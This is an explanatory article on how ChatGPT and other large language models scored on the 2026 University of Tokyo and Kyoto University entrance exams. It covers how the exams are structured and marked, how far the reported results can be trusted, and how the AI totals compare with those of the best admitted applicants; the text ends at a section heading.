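# ChatGPT's scores on the 2026 University of Tokyo and Kyoto University entrance exams

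## What was tested, and how do the two universities' entrance exams work?

On 27 April 2026, LifePrompt, an AI startup in Tokyo, announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT had scored higher than any admitted applicant on that year's entrance exams for the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University. The company ran the test with the newspaper Nikkei and the cram school Kawaijuku. ChatGPT scored 503.59 out of 550 points on the University of Tokyo's science papers. The best admitted applicant scored 453, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*.

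### Two stages of admission

Applicants to Japanese national universities usually take two rounds of exams. The first is the Common Test, a nationwide machine-marked exam held each January. Its purpose is to judge how well applicants have learned the basics of high school, according to the education ministry's rules for the 2026 test, *令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト実施要項* (MEXT, 2025). Every university that uses the test uses the same questions on the same dates. In 2026 these were 17 and 18 January, according to Juntendo University's *前期共通テスト利用選抜*, for applicants to its medical school.

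The Common Test consists of separate papers, and each university chooses which to require. The Japan Association of National Universities (JANU) publishes the list of papers. According to its *令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト出題教科・科目の出題方法等* (2025), the Japanese paper lasts 90 minutes, carries 200 points and covers modern writing, classical Japanese and classical Chinese. A single subject from history, geography or civics takes 60 minutes and carries 100 points.

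In late February each university holds a second-stage exam, a written exam that it sets and marks itself. Tokyo's took place on 25 and 26 February 2026, according to Nagase's *【東進調査】2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026), a release from the company behind the Toshin cram schools, which ran its own AI trial on the same papers. Kyoto examined its applicants on the same two days, according to Kyoto University's *令和８年度京都大学一般選抜学生募集要項* (2025), the admission guidelines for 2026. ChatGPT answered all the papers from both universities, including both of Tokyo's sets. No human applicant could have taken both universities' exams in 2026, or both Tokyo sets, because national universities let an applicant try for only one place in this February round.

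A low Common Test score can eliminate an applicant before February. When applications exceed a set multiple of the places available, Tokyo lets only the applicants with the highest Common Test scores go on to the second stage. In the 2025 round, the multiple was about 2.3 for its largest science category and about 3.0 for its medical category. Kyoto's law faculty can do the same when applications exceed about 3.5 times its places.

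### Tokyo's two tracks and six categories

Applicants to the University of Tokyo choose one of six categories, three on the humanities track and three on the science track, rather than a department. Students spend their first two years in general education before moving to a faculty. All three categories on a track take the same written papers, so LifePrompt could compare one ChatGPT score per track with the scores of applicants admitted to that track's three categories.

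The places and destinations below come from the University of Tokyo's 2025 admission guidelines, *令和７(2025)年度東京大学入学者募集要項* (2024), and the scores come from its results for that year, *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025). The passing minimum is the lowest total among admitted applicants in a category.

| Category | Places | Leads mainly to | Passing minimum, 2025 (of 550) | Average admitted score, 2025 |
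|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities I | 401 | Law | 336.29 | 359.74 |
| Humanities II | 353 | Economics | 332.24 | 355.81 |
| Humanities III | 469 | Letters, education | 321.93 | 344.12 |
| Science I | 1,108 | Engineering, science | 321.00 | 348.86 |
| Science II | 532 | Agriculture, pharmacy, science | 313.15 | 333.25 |
| Science III | 97 | Medicine | 368.67 | 395.27 |

Science III is reputed to be the hardest admission category in Japan. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) repeats that view, and Nagase shares it. The difficulty comes from how well the applicants do, not how many there are. In 2025 the lowest-scoring person admitted to Science III scored about 20 points above the average person admitted to Science I on the same papers. The number of applicants per place is similar to that of other science categories, with 4.3 for Science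 III and 4.2 for Science II in 2024. News reports compared ChatGPT with the best Science III applicant because of the category's difficulty.

The table shows that in 2025 around 58 percent of the 550 points was enough to get into Science I, and 67 percent was enough for Science III. Successful applicants routinely lose a third of the marks or more.

Science III applicants must also handwrite a statement on why they want to study medicine and attend an interview on a third day. The University of Tokyo uses the interview to judge motivation, reasoning, ethics and communication, and can reject an applicant whatever their exam total. ChatGPT's score covers only the exam papers.

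### How Tokyo adds up the points

Tokyo requires Common Test papers worth 1,000 points in all. On the science track these are:

- Japanese, mathematics, a foreign language and a pair of sciences, at 200 points each
- one subject from history, geography or civics, at 100 points
- information (computing and data), at 100 points

The humanities track requires two subjects from history, geography and civics and gives less weight to science, but its total is also 1,000 points. The total was 900 until 2025, when the information paper was added.

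The university then shrinks the Common Test total to 110 points and adds the marks from the second-stage papers, which carry 440:

**Total (of 550) = Common Test score × 110/1,000 + second-stage marks (of 440)**

In 2025, the average Common Test score among applicants who passed the first cut for Science III was almost exactly 900. That score converts to 99 points. An applicant who then earns 300 of the 440 second-stage marks has a total of 399, a little above the average for those admitted that year.

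So the Common Test matters mainly for reaching the second stage. An extra 100 points in January adds 11 to the final total, less than a tenth of what the science track's mathematics paper is worth. The written papers in February make up four-fifths of the final score and are divided as follows.

| Paper | Science track | Humanities track |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 80 points, 100 minutes | 120 points, 150 minutes |
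| Mathematics | 120 points, 150 minutes | 80 points, 100 minutes |
| Two of physics, chemistry, biology, earth science | 120 points, 150 minutes | – |
| Two of Japanese history, world history, geography | – | 120 points, 150 minutes |
| Foreign language | 120 points, 120 minutes | 120 points, 120 minutes |
| Second-stage total | 440 points | 440 points |
| Common Test after scaling | 110 points | 110 points |
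| Total | 550 points | 550 points |

These allocations are from the 2025 guidelines. The 2026 totals were again out of 550.

The two mathematics papers differ in content as well as weight. The science paper covers the whole high school course, including complex numbers, plane curves and the advanced calculus at the end of the syllabus, all of which the humanities paper leaves out. Only the humanities track has a written history paper, so ChatGPT's poor marks in world history lowered its humanities total but did not affect its science total of 503.59.

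In January 2026, LifePrompt tested ChatGPT on the Common Test alone. It achieved 97 percent accuracy across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine and its lowest score, 90 percent, in Japanese, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. If the same overall rate held for the subjects Tokyo requires, ChatGPT would earn about 107 of the 110 Common Test points, so differences in its total score would depend almost entirely on the other 440 points.

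### Why Kyoto's totals are different

At Kyoto, each faculty decides how much the Common Test counts, which of its subjects count and how many points each written paper carries. The law faculty, for example, scales the Common Test from 950 points to 285 and adds 600 points of second-stage papers: 200 for a foreign language, 150 each for Japanese and mathematics, and 100 for history or geography. The Common Test therefore makes up almost a third of the 885-point total, compared with a fifth at Tokyo.

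Other faculties use the Common Test differently. In the science stream of Kyoto's Faculty of Integrated Human Studies, Common Test marks in Japanese, mathematics, science and foreign languages count only towards the first round of screening. The test contributes 125 of the 825 points in the final score, from information and one subject in history, geography or civics.

Kyoto University's maximum total in 2026 ranged from 750 in the Faculty of Letters to 1,275 in Medicine, according to the official results in its *2026年度 入試の状況等*. (Medicine here means the department that trains doctors, which also interviews applicants on 27 February.) A score of 600 would be 68 percent of the marks in Law but 47 percent in Medicine, so raw totals from different Kyoto faculties are not comparable. The score rate, or the percentage of available marks earned, is the safer measure.

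### What kind of answers the papers demand

Students answer the Common Test by selecting options that a machine can mark, while the second-stage exams mostly require written answers. Across subjects, the University of Tokyo's guidelines generally limit the required knowledge to the high school syllabus. The university intends the difficulty to come from connecting that knowledge and explaining the result.

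In mathematics, applicants must reach the correct answer and show their reasoning clearly enough for another person to follow, which in practice means writing full solutions and proofs. On the science exams, they must reason quantitatively about natural phenomena and explain their conclusions clearly.

The Japanese paper covers modern prose, classical Japanese and classical Chinese on both tracks. Nearly all its questions require written answers, and at least one always requires a longer passage. History and geography questions require short essays, some based on maps, charts and tables. The university says it values analysis more than memorized detail in these subjects.

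English mixes formats. It includes about 30 minutes of listening and some machine-marked questions, alongside translation and composition.

An AI model taking these exams therefore has to read diagrams, maps and pages of Japanese text as well as solve the problems. Much of the exams cannot be marked with a fixed answer key, so someone has to read each essay or proof and decide how many marks it deserves.

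### The organisations and the models

Teachers at Kawaijuku, one of Japan's large cram schools (private schools that prepare students for university entrance exams), marked the written answers. Neither university took part in the marking.

LifePrompt ran the models and announced the totals. The company had also tested OpenAI models on Tokyo's exam in 2024 and 2025, so the 2026 trial (the "LifePrompt test") was its third. Nikkei (Nihon Keizai Shimbun), Japan's main business newspaper, was a partner in the study and published its own report on 27 April.

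The test covered OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, which relays the Nikkei report. All three are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. They can also take images as input.

The headline result comes from GPT-5.2 Thinking, one of several models available in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, about five weeks before the Common Test. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) recommends it for harder tasks, including step-by-step mathematics and logic.

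OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day as the ChatGPT model that LifePrompt tested. It described Pro as its smartest option for difficult questions and charged developers twelve times as much for it. Asia Business Daily calls the three tested models each company's most advanced offering, which is not quite right for OpenAI.

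## How were the models tested and graded, and how far can the scores be trusted?

LifePrompt converted the exam questions into image files, according to Kyodo News, so ChatGPT received text, diagrams and maps much as they appear on the printed page. The model had to recognise the Japanese characters before it could solve anything, and misreading one symbol could lose it marks even if its later reasoning was sound. Nagase avoided most of that risk in the Toshin trial by typing out the text and supplying only the figures as images.

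Each model then generated its answers. Teachers at Kawaijuku did the marking, but only for written answers, according to Asia News Network. The other questions, such as the machine-marked ones in Tokyo's English paper, have fixed answers, so anyone with the key can score them.

Finally, LifePrompt added ChatGPT's own Common Test result. It did not assume a perfect January score or borrow one from a human applicant. No press report splits the total into its two parts, but the decimals make it possible to work out the split. ChatGPT averaged 96.9 percent in the January trial, and 96.9 percent of the 110 Common Test points is 106.59. Subtracting that from the science total leaves a whole number:

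**503.59 = 397 (written papers, of 440) + 106.59 (Common Test, of 110)**

If the guess about the Common Test share were wrong, subtracting it from the total would leave a whole number only about one time in a hundred, so the split is very probably right. With that split, ChatGPT earned about 90 percent of the written marks on the science track.

The match also suggests that LifePrompt may have scaled ChatGPT's unweighted average of 96.9 across all 15 subjects it attempted, instead of adding up the papers that a science applicant needs. Tokyo counts only certain Common Test papers and gives some more weight than others. The choice of method would make little difference to the total score, because the Common Test counts for so little of it.

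### The Common Test trial in January

LifePrompt and Nikkei ran the Common Test trial as soon as the exam ended, and Nikkei published the results two days later, on 20 January. GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026), which relays the Nikkei report, gives average scores per subject of 96.9 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 91.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with every subject converted to a 100-point scale. The gap between the two models amounts to about six points of the University of Tokyo's 550-point total.

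ChatGPT got full marks in nine subjects, including mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economics, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026). These were its first perfect scores on the Common Test. LifePrompt had run the same kind of trial three times before, in July 2023, January 2024 and January 2025.

ChatGPT's weakest subject was Japanese, at 90 percent, which was not far below the others in which it lost marks. If it scored 100 in nine subjects and averaged 96.9 over all 15, it must have averaged about 92 in the remaining six. These results gave no sign of the 25 percent it would later score on Tokyo's written world history paper.

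Readers have to take less on trust with the January Common Test scores than with the scores on the February written papers. Every Common Test question has an official answer, so nobody had to judge how good a response was. The open questions about the Common Test scores are about how LifePrompt set up the model.

### What the press reports leave out

Nobody could repeat the LifePrompt test from the accounts in Kyodo News, Asia Business Daily and Asia News Network. They name the models and describe the main steps, but they do not give:

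- the prompts, meaning the instructions that LifePrompt sent along with the images
- the thinking setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers
- whether the model could search the web or run computer code
- how long each paper took
- how many times LifePrompt ran each paper and, if more than once, which attempt it counted
- how LifePrompt told the model about length limits
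- whether the teachers knew that they were marking an AI's answers

The prompt and access to code could both change the score considerably. A model told to show every step of a proof should earn more marks than one told to give only the answer. Running code would give the model a calculator and a way to check its algebra, neither of which human applicants have.

Some questions state a maximum number of characters, but others limit length by the number of ruled lines on the answer sheet, which a model doesn't receive if it is given only the question. Nagase counted each line as 30 characters and stated the resulting limit. In LifePrompt's test, Kawaijuku's teachers deducted points from answers that ran too long, according to Asia Business Daily.

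A score for one of the models in the ChatGPT app is a poor guide to what someone using another will get. In a later test in South Korea, Jung (2026), *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, tried several chatbots on the English reading and mathematics questions of that country's university entrance exam. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used through a paid account, answered all 74 correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, although GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored full marks in mathematics on Japan's Common Test ten months earlier. The exams are different, and Jung warns that the Korean test was not a controlled ranking because timings, settings and tool use varied.

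LifePrompt also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it helps companies adopt AI and uses the exam trials to promote adoption. In slides from October 2025, LifePrompt (2025) says it chose university entrance exams because most Japanese people know them well, and concludes from the results that anyone can now cheaply hire a mind of University of Tokyo standard. When the company announced the 2026 scores, its head, Satoshi Endo, advised businesses to adopt AI while considering how they will operate in 10 to 20 years.

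This gives readers little reason to suspect the scores, though it is a reason to want the full method. LifePrompt did not mark the written answers, and Nikkei was a partner in the study. The company also announced that ChatGPT had failed Tokyo's exam in 2024, and the 2026 results include the very poor mark in world history.

### Could ChatGPT have seen the answers?

A language model can score well on an exam without solving the problems if its training data contained the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a common objection to AI test scores.

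OpenAI released GPT-5.2 five weeks before the Common Test and eleven weeks before the second-stage exams, so the model as released could not have learned from either. Its training data very probably included past papers with worked solutions, but human applicants also spend years practising on them, so this is closer to preparation than to cheating.

Web search is a more serious worry. Japanese cram schools publish solutions to the University of Tokyo's papers soon after the exam. Nagase's staff had model answers ready on exam day, and the company ran its own trial immediately after the exams ended because it expected questions and answers to spread online. LifePrompt announced its results two months later, and the press reports don't give the date it ran the models or whether search was off. It would help to know whether LifePrompt used the ChatGPT app, where the model can search the web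 without being told to, or OpenAI's interface for developers, where it can search only if the developer has switched that on.

OpenAI could also have updated the model between December and the day of the test, adding newer information without changing the model's name. This seems less likely to matter than search, because the update would have to include these exam papers within weeks of their publication.

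Judging by its marks, ChatGPT does not seem to have copied its answers. Cram schools write model answers for world history as well as mathematics, and copying one would have earned far more than the 25 percent ChatGPT got in world history. But it might have searched on some questions and not on others, so the marks can't rule out copying entirely.

The Toshin trial is better evidence because it took place on the exam days, when there was hardly anything online to copy. GPT-5.2 still earned at least 80 percent of the written marks on both tracks. The model clearly did not need leaked answers to score very highly on these papers, though this does not prove that LifePrompt's own test was free of them.

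LifePrompt's choice of models is also mildly reassuring, because it did not pick the ones with the most recent training. By the end of February, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nagase used both, but LifePrompt stayed with the older Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It probably wanted to use the models from its January trial for the second stage as well, which is also the only way to get a total score for a single system.

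### How reliable are Kawaijuku's marks?

The universities do not publish their marking schemes. Applicants know that Tokyo's science mathematics paper carries 120 points, but not how many points an examiner takes off for a gap in a proof. For the Toshin trial, Nagase's staff therefore wrote their own model answers, decided how many points each question was worth and set their own rules for partial credit. Kawaijuku's teachers also had to mark without the official schemes, so ChatGPT's marks for written answers are estimates by experienced people of what the university would have given.

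Kawaijuku marked ChatGPT's answers, while the University of Tokyo's own examiners gave the best admitted applicant 453. If Kawaijuku marked more generously than the university, part of ChatGPT's lead is due to the difference in marking.

To explain ChatGPT's lead on the science track, generous marking would have to account for about 50 of the 397 points it earned on the written papers. Most of those 397 points came from papers that leave little room for disagreement. ChatGPT got all 120 points in mathematics, about 90 percent in English, and over 90 percent in physics and chemistry, for a total of roughly 336. The remaining 60 or so came from Japanese, the paper that depends most on a marker's opinion. If the university's examiners had given ChatGPT's Japanese answers only half as many points, its total would still have been around 473. To bring it down to 453 and erase the lead, they would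 have had to take away most of the Japanese marks or find serious faults in the mathematics and science that Kawaijuku's teachers missed.

The humanities result is less secure. ChatGPT scored 452, only 18 points more than the best admitted applicant, who scored 434. Japanese and the two papers from history and geography are worth 240 points together on this track. If the university marked those papers just 8 percentage points more strictly than Kawaijuku did, ChatGPT would no longer be ahead. The cram school's teachers could equally have been stricter than the university, in which case the real lead is larger.

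It is also unclear whether the teachers knew whose work they were marking. Some of them had also marked ChatGPT's answers in 2025, and Asia Business Daily quotes them as saying that the written arguments had improved significantly since then. That comparison suggests they knew at some point that the answers came from an AI, though LifePrompt may have told them only after the marking. A marker who knows this might be impressed by fluent prose or might look harder for mistakes. The results show little sign of general leniency or hostility, since the teachers gave ChatGPT a quarter of the marks in world history and Gemini about 80 percent on the same paper.

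A stronger design would have mixed the AI's answers with human applicants' answers, all typed in the same format, and had the same teachers mark them without knowing which were which. Since the applicants could look up their official scores, their answers would also have shown how Kawaijuku's marking compares with the university's. No press account mentions this being done. But some of the same teachers marked the answers in both years, which makes it less likely that ChatGPT's improvement since 2025 comes from a change of markers.

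### Could it have been a lucky run?

Language models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If LifePrompt ran each paper once, another run could have scored higher or lower than 503.59. If it reported the best of several attempts, the score overstates what ChatGPT would usually get.

A rough calculation shows how wide that range might be. If the 440 written points came from 40 questions worth 11 points each, and ChatGPT had a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, the standard deviation of its written mark would be about 21 points. Most attempts would land within that distance of the average, and only one or two in a hundred would fall behind the best science applicant.

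On the humanities track, ChatGPT scored about 79 percent on the written exam, assuming the Common Test added the same 106.59 points. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 28 points, so ChatGPT would lose its 18-point lead in roughly one attempt in four.

This calculation simplifies how real exams work. Partial credit makes totals steadier, as do questions so easy or so hard that the model would get the same result every time. A misread diagram has the opposite effect because it can ruin several connected answers at once. The calculation is still good enough to show that luck is a weak explanation for the science result and a plausible one for part of the humanities result.

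Other attempts also produced high scores. Gemini scored 496 on the science track in the LifePrompt test, also far above 453, and it is unlikely that two companies' models were both so lucky on the same papers. The Toshin trial was in effect another attempt by GPT-5.2, with different prompts and different markers. It scored at least 80 percent there, or 352 of the 440 written points. Adding ChatGPT's Common Test result brings the total to about 459, slightly above the best science applicant's score and comfortably above the best humanities applicant's. The Toshin trial therefore gives the humanities lead some support, provided that its markers were not unusually lenient.

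### How did the conditions differ from a real exam?

Human applicants have 150 minutes for science mathematics and sit the whole set of papers over two days, so they run out of time, get tired and make careless mistakes. In the Toshin trial, the models needed one or two minutes for a history paper and less than 20 minutes for mathematics. The press reports don't give LifePrompt's timings, but a time limit probably wouldn't have lowered ChatGPT's score. Part of its advantage over the best applicant is speed, since a human with unlimited time would also score more than 453.

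Applicants write by hand in the space on the answer sheet, while ChatGPT produced typed text, which is easier to read and takes no effort to revise. Typing doesn't help on the few questions that ask for a drawing, where a model that writes text has to describe the figure or produce it some other way.

Part of the English paper is a listening test, and the coverage does not explain how LifePrompt gave it to ChatGPT, since images cannot include sound. LifePrompt may have supplied the recording separately or provided a transcript, which would have turned the listening test into a reading test. ChatGPT's 90 percent in English is hard to compare exactly with a human score without knowing which it received.

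These differences, such as ChatGPT typing its solutions, matter little to a company that wants to know whether it can solve advanced problems in Japanese. They matter more when people compare the model's ability with an applicant's, because an entrance exam measures what someone can do unaided in a fixed time.

The LifePrompt test did not include the interviews for medical applicants, so ChatGPT beat the best exam score among admitted applicants without going through the full admissions process. Tokyo's interview also slightly affects the score comparison, because the university publishes the highest total among admitted applicants. If someone scored above 453 in Science III and then failed the interview, that score would not appear in the published results.

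## By how much did ChatGPT beat the best applicants at Tokyo and Kyoto?

ChatGPT scored 50 points higher than the best admitted applicant on Tokyo's science track and 18 points higher on the humanities track. At Kyoto, it led by 36 points in Law and 78 in Medicine. The maximum scores differ, so the table also gives each lead as a share of the maximum.

| Exam | Maximum | ChatGPT | Top admitted score | Average admitted score | Passing minimum | Lead | Lead as share of maximum |
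|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, science | 550 | 503.59 | 453.60 (Science III) | – | about 346 (Science III) | 50 | 9.1% |
| Tokyo, humanities | 550 | 452 | 434 (Humanities III) | – | 316.32 (Humanities III) | 18 | 3.3% |
| Kyoto, Law | 885 | 771 | 734.91 | 601.63 | 558.08 | 36 | 4.1% |
| Kyoto, Medicine | 1,275 | 1,176 | 1,098.25 | 940.75 | 876.62 | 78 | 6.1% |

Kyodo News and Tokyo Weekender both report ChatGPT's totals in whole points, so they give 503 for Tokyo science. The human scores for Kyoto come from Kyoto University's official results.

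Tokyo's minimums and the exact top score of 453.60 come from AcademicJobs' *Breaking Down UTokyo's 2026 General Selection Announcement*, an article on a recruitment site. It marks some minimums as approximate and gives no averages. It contains at least one error. It says the Science I minimum fell by 9.76 points, but the University of Tokyo's 2025 minimum was 321.00, which makes the fall 17.61 points. Its top score agrees with the 453 that Kyodo News attributes to the university.

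Kyodo News drops decimals instead of rounding, so it prints Kyoto Law's 734.91 as 734. If it did the same with ChatGPT's other totals, the leads based on them could be up to one point too small, which is too little to change the overall result for any of the four exams.

### How large are these leads?

In Tokyo's Science III, the best applicant admitted scored about 107 points more than the last one admitted, and ChatGPT beat the best by nearly half that much. Its lead was about a third of the equivalent gap in Kyoto Medicine, about a fifth in Kyoto Law, and only about 15 percent in Tokyo's Humanities III.

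ChatGPT lost fewer than half as many points as the best science applicant at Tokyo, 46 compared with 96. The gap was much smaller on the humanities track, where ChatGPT lost 98 points and the best applicant lost 116.

ChatGPT would have passed in any case. It scored 200 points above the Science I minimum of 303.39 and more than 120 above the highest humanities minimum, which was about 330 for Humanities II. Nagase puts the usual passing minimum at around 60 percent of the combined total, or 330 points. ChatGPT's lower total, in humanities, was 82 percent.

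The best human applicants also scored far above the average admitted applicant. In Kyoto Law, the top applicant beat that average by 133 points, and ChatGPT beat it by 169.

### Why were the science leads bigger?

ChatGPT's best subjects, mathematics and science, count for much more in some totals than in others. On Tokyo's science track, the written papers in mathematics and science are worth 240 of the 550 points, or 44 percent. On the humanities track, which has no written science paper, mathematics is worth 80 points, or 15 percent. Kyoto Law is similar, with 150 of its 885 points for mathematics, or 17 percent. Mathematics and science count for far more at Kyoto Medicine than at Kyoto Law.

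ChatGPT led by more in the two exams heavy in mathematics and science than in the other two. Four exams are too few to prove a general pattern, but the marks in individual subjects fit this one. According to Asia Business Daily, ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics on both tracks at both universities and over 90 percent in physics and chemistry, but did worse in Japanese and history.

ChatGPT's lead was smaller in Kyoto Medicine than in Tokyo science because the best human applicant scored higher in Kyoto, not because of the weights. ChatGPT earned 92.2 percent of the marks in Kyoto Medicine and 91.6 percent in Tokyo science, while the best applicants earned 86.1 and 82.5 percent. Kyoto's papers may have been easier for strong applicants in 2026, its examiners may have marked more generously, or its best applicant may have been exceptionally good. We can't tell which from the totals alone.

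The Common Test also limits how large a lead anyone can have in Kyoto Law, because it makes up almost a third of the total and the strongest applicants get nearly everything right on it. At Tokyo in 2025, the highest Common Test score in each of the six categories was between 973 and 990 out of 1,000. ChatGPT averaged 96.9 percent in its Common Test trial in January, so it had little or no advantage over such applicants. Nearly all of its lead in Law must come from the 600 points of written papers.

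### Splitting the Tokyo totals

The decimals in ChatGPT's science total suggest that 106.59 of its points came from the Common Test, which leaves an estimated 397 of the 440 written points. On the humanities track, the estimate is 346, assuming press reports dropped the decimals from a total of 452.59.

The same approach gives a range for the best human applicant's score on the written papers. In 2025, applicants who passed the first cut for Science III averaged about 99 of the 110 Common Test points, and the best of them had about 109. If the top applicant in 2026 was in that range, 345 to 354 of their 453.60 points came from the written papers. ChatGPT's lead on those papers was therefore roughly 43 to 52 points, which accounts for most or all of its overall lead.

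The estimate for the humanities track can be extended using ChatGPT's scores on individual papers: full marks in mathematics, about 90 percent in English and 25 percent in world history. The table is based on the assumption that LifePrompt counted world history as one of the two history and geography papers, each worth 60 points.

| Part of the humanities total | Points available | ChatGPT's points (estimate) |
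|---|---|---|
| Common Test | 110 | 107 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 80 |
| English | 120 | 108 |
| World history | 60 | 15 |
| Japanese and the second history or geography paper | 180 | 143 |
| Total | 550 | 453 |

(The total is 452.59 before rounding.)

ChatGPT lost about 94 points on the written humanities papers, 45 of them in world history. If it had scored 80 percent on that paper, as Google's Gemini did, it would have had 33 more points and a lead of about 51, almost exactly its lead on the science track. Its humanities lead was therefore narrow largely because of one bad paper, and less because of its performance on the humanities papers as a whole.

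The estimate also shows that the 25 percent mark reported for history can apply to only one of the papers in the total. Tokyo Weekender says ChatGPT scored around 25 percent on "essay-based history questions", which could mean every history paper, while Asia Business Daily gives 25 percent for world history only. If ChatGPT had scored 25 percent on both of its history and geography papers, it would have earned 30 points from them. Even with a perfect Common Test score, it would then have needed about 124 points in Japanese to reach 452, and the Japanese paper is worth only 120.

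### Would ChatGPT have beaten earlier years' best applicants?

Human scores on Tokyo's science track were unusually low in 2026. The next table compares ChatGPT's 2026 totals with those of the best admitted applicants from each of three years. The applicants' scores for 2024 and 2025 are the university's official figures.

| Year | Best science applicant | ChatGPT's lead | Best humanities applicant | ChatGPT's lead |
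|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 464.19 | 39 | 441.62 | 10 |
| 2025 | 473.06 | 31 | 438.54 | 13 |
| 2026 | 453.60 | 50 | 434 | 18 |

ChatGPT's totals are higher than all of them. Its lead over the best science applicant of 2025 would have been 5.6 percent of the maximum score instead of 9.1 percent.

The top science score fell by 19 points from 2025, the Science I minimum by 18 and the Science III minimum by about 23. The similar falls in the top and minimum scores suggest that the exam was harder, not just that 2026 lacked one outstanding applicant. The harder exam could account for about 20 points of ChatGPT's 50-point lead, which would leave a lead of about 30 in a more typical year. This estimate is rough, because applicants took different papers each year and ChatGPT's totals are for the 2026 papers. A hard paper can also lower a model's score.

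On the humanities track the fall was much smaller. The top score dropped by about 4 points and the Humanities III minimum by 6.

Most of the change on the science track must come from the written papers. AcademicJobs' *UTokyo 2026 Entrance Exam Difficulty* cites several cram schools that considered the science papers the hardest in recent memory. *2026年共通テスト ビジュアルデータ分析* (2026), by the educational publisher Obunsha, found that average Common Test scores also fell overall, with Japanese, informatics, physics and one of the mathematics papers contributing most. But Tokyo scales the Common Test down so much that an applicant would have to lose about 180 of its 1,000 points to lose 20 from the final total. Humanities applicants also took the harder Common Test, but their totals hardly changed.

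### Did ChatGPT come top in every Kyoto faculty?

Kyodo News gives ChatGPT's totals only for Law and Medicine at Kyoto University. According to Asia Business Daily, Nikkei reported that ChatGPT beat the top score in every track and faculty at both universities.

Because Kyoto's faculties draw on a common set of papers, LifePrompt could work out many totals from one set of answers. The university's 2026 results list 19 top scores, because some faculties admit students by department or have separate humanities and science intakes. These are the highest as a share of the maximum:

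| Faculty or department | Maximum | Top admitted score | Score rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1,275 | 1,098.25 | 86.1% |
| Letters | 750 | 638.46 | 85.1% |
| Law | 885 | 734.91 | 83.0% |
| Economics (humanities intake) | 850 | 696.62 | 82.0% |
| Science | 1,225 | 996.00 | 81.3% |
| Informatics (in Engineering) | 1,025 | 822.62 | 80.3% |

The other 13 top scores were all below 78 percent, and the lowest, in Human Health Sciences, was 66 percent. ChatGPT earned 87 percent in Law and 92 percent in Medicine, so it probably beat most of those 13 scores comfortably.

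ChatGPT's lead is less certain in the Faculty of Letters, because the English-language reports give no total for it. The Nikkei claim implies that ChatGPT still beat the best applicant there. That applicant earned a larger share of the marks than the best in Law, even though the average admitted applicant in Letters had only 69 percent. If ChatGPT had earned the same share in Letters as in Law, it would have scored about 653 and won by 15 points. A share two percentage points lower would have tied it with the best applicant. Letters weights the papers differently, so ChatGPT's actual lead could be larger or smaller.

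### Which Kyoto papers went well, and which went badly?

ChatGPT got full marks on five papers: both mathematics papers at each university and chemistry at Kyoto.

The news reports don't give ChatGPT's marks on Kyoto's other papers, but the totals show roughly where it lost points. In Law, a Common Test score of 96.9 percent would be worth about 276 of 285 points. That leaves 495 of 600 for the written papers, or 82 percent. Mathematics accounts for 150 of those, so ChatGPT must have earned about 345 of the 450 points available in the foreign language, Japanese and history or geography, or 77 percent.

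This is close to its result on the corresponding Tokyo papers, where it earned about 74 percent of the non-mathematics marks on the humanities track. Its weakness in these subjects therefore appeared under both universities' questions and marking standards.

It is harder to say whether ChatGPT did as badly in history or geography at Kyoto as it did in world history at Tokyo. If it got 90 percent in English, as at Tokyo, and about 76 percent in Japanese, roughly what its science total at Tokyo implies, it would have earned about half the marks in history or geography. This estimate is loose because any error in the English and Japanese figures carries over into it. A mark as low as 25 percent would require about 91 percent in English and Japanese combined, which seems unlikely given ChatGPT's trouble with Japanese at Tokyo.

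In Medicine, ChatGPT lost only 99 of the 1,275 points. It lost none in mathematics, and none in chemistry if LifePrompt used that paper as one of the sciences. In that case, the lost points must have come from the other science paper, English, Japanese and the Common Test.

### What does the top admitted score leave out?

The top admitted score is the highest total among applicants admitted through one route. Both universities also admit some students through other routes, and these students have no total on the same scale. Tokyo accepted 93 applicants through school recommendations in 2026, according to AcademicJobs. Kyoto accepted 171 through its special admissions, which can consider achievements such as results in mathematics and science olympiads. Some of Japan's strongest students may well be among them. Kyoto's Law and Economics scores also exclude the applicants from foreign schools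 whom it selects separately.

The top score at either university is also not necessarily the best that any student in Japan could have achieved. For example, a medical applicant who got the top score at Kyoto could not also take Tokyo's exam.

This margin also depends on a single applicant's score. At Tokyo, the best science score rose by 9 points between 2024 and 2025 and then fell by 19. The average score of admitted applicants is steadier because one exceptional applicant has little effect on it. ChatGPT scored well above the averages, beating the average person admitted to Kyoto Medicine by 235 points.

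Both universities publish the top score only as a combined total, so outsiders cannot tell how the best science applicant did in mathematics, where ChatGPT got full marks, or whether the best humanities applicant also struggled with world history. ChatGPT had the highest total, but it probably did not have the highest mark on every paper, and almost certainly not in world history, where it got only a quarter of the marks.

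## How did ChatGPT get full marks in science mathematics?

ChatGPT earned all 120 points on Tokyo's science mathematics paper. In LifePrompt's trial a year earlier, an older OpenAI model had earned only 38, according to Asia News Network. Without the extra 82 points, ChatGPT would not have beaten the best admitted applicant in 2026. Its total would have been about 422, still enough for Science III but 32 points below that applicant's score.

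### How hard was the paper?

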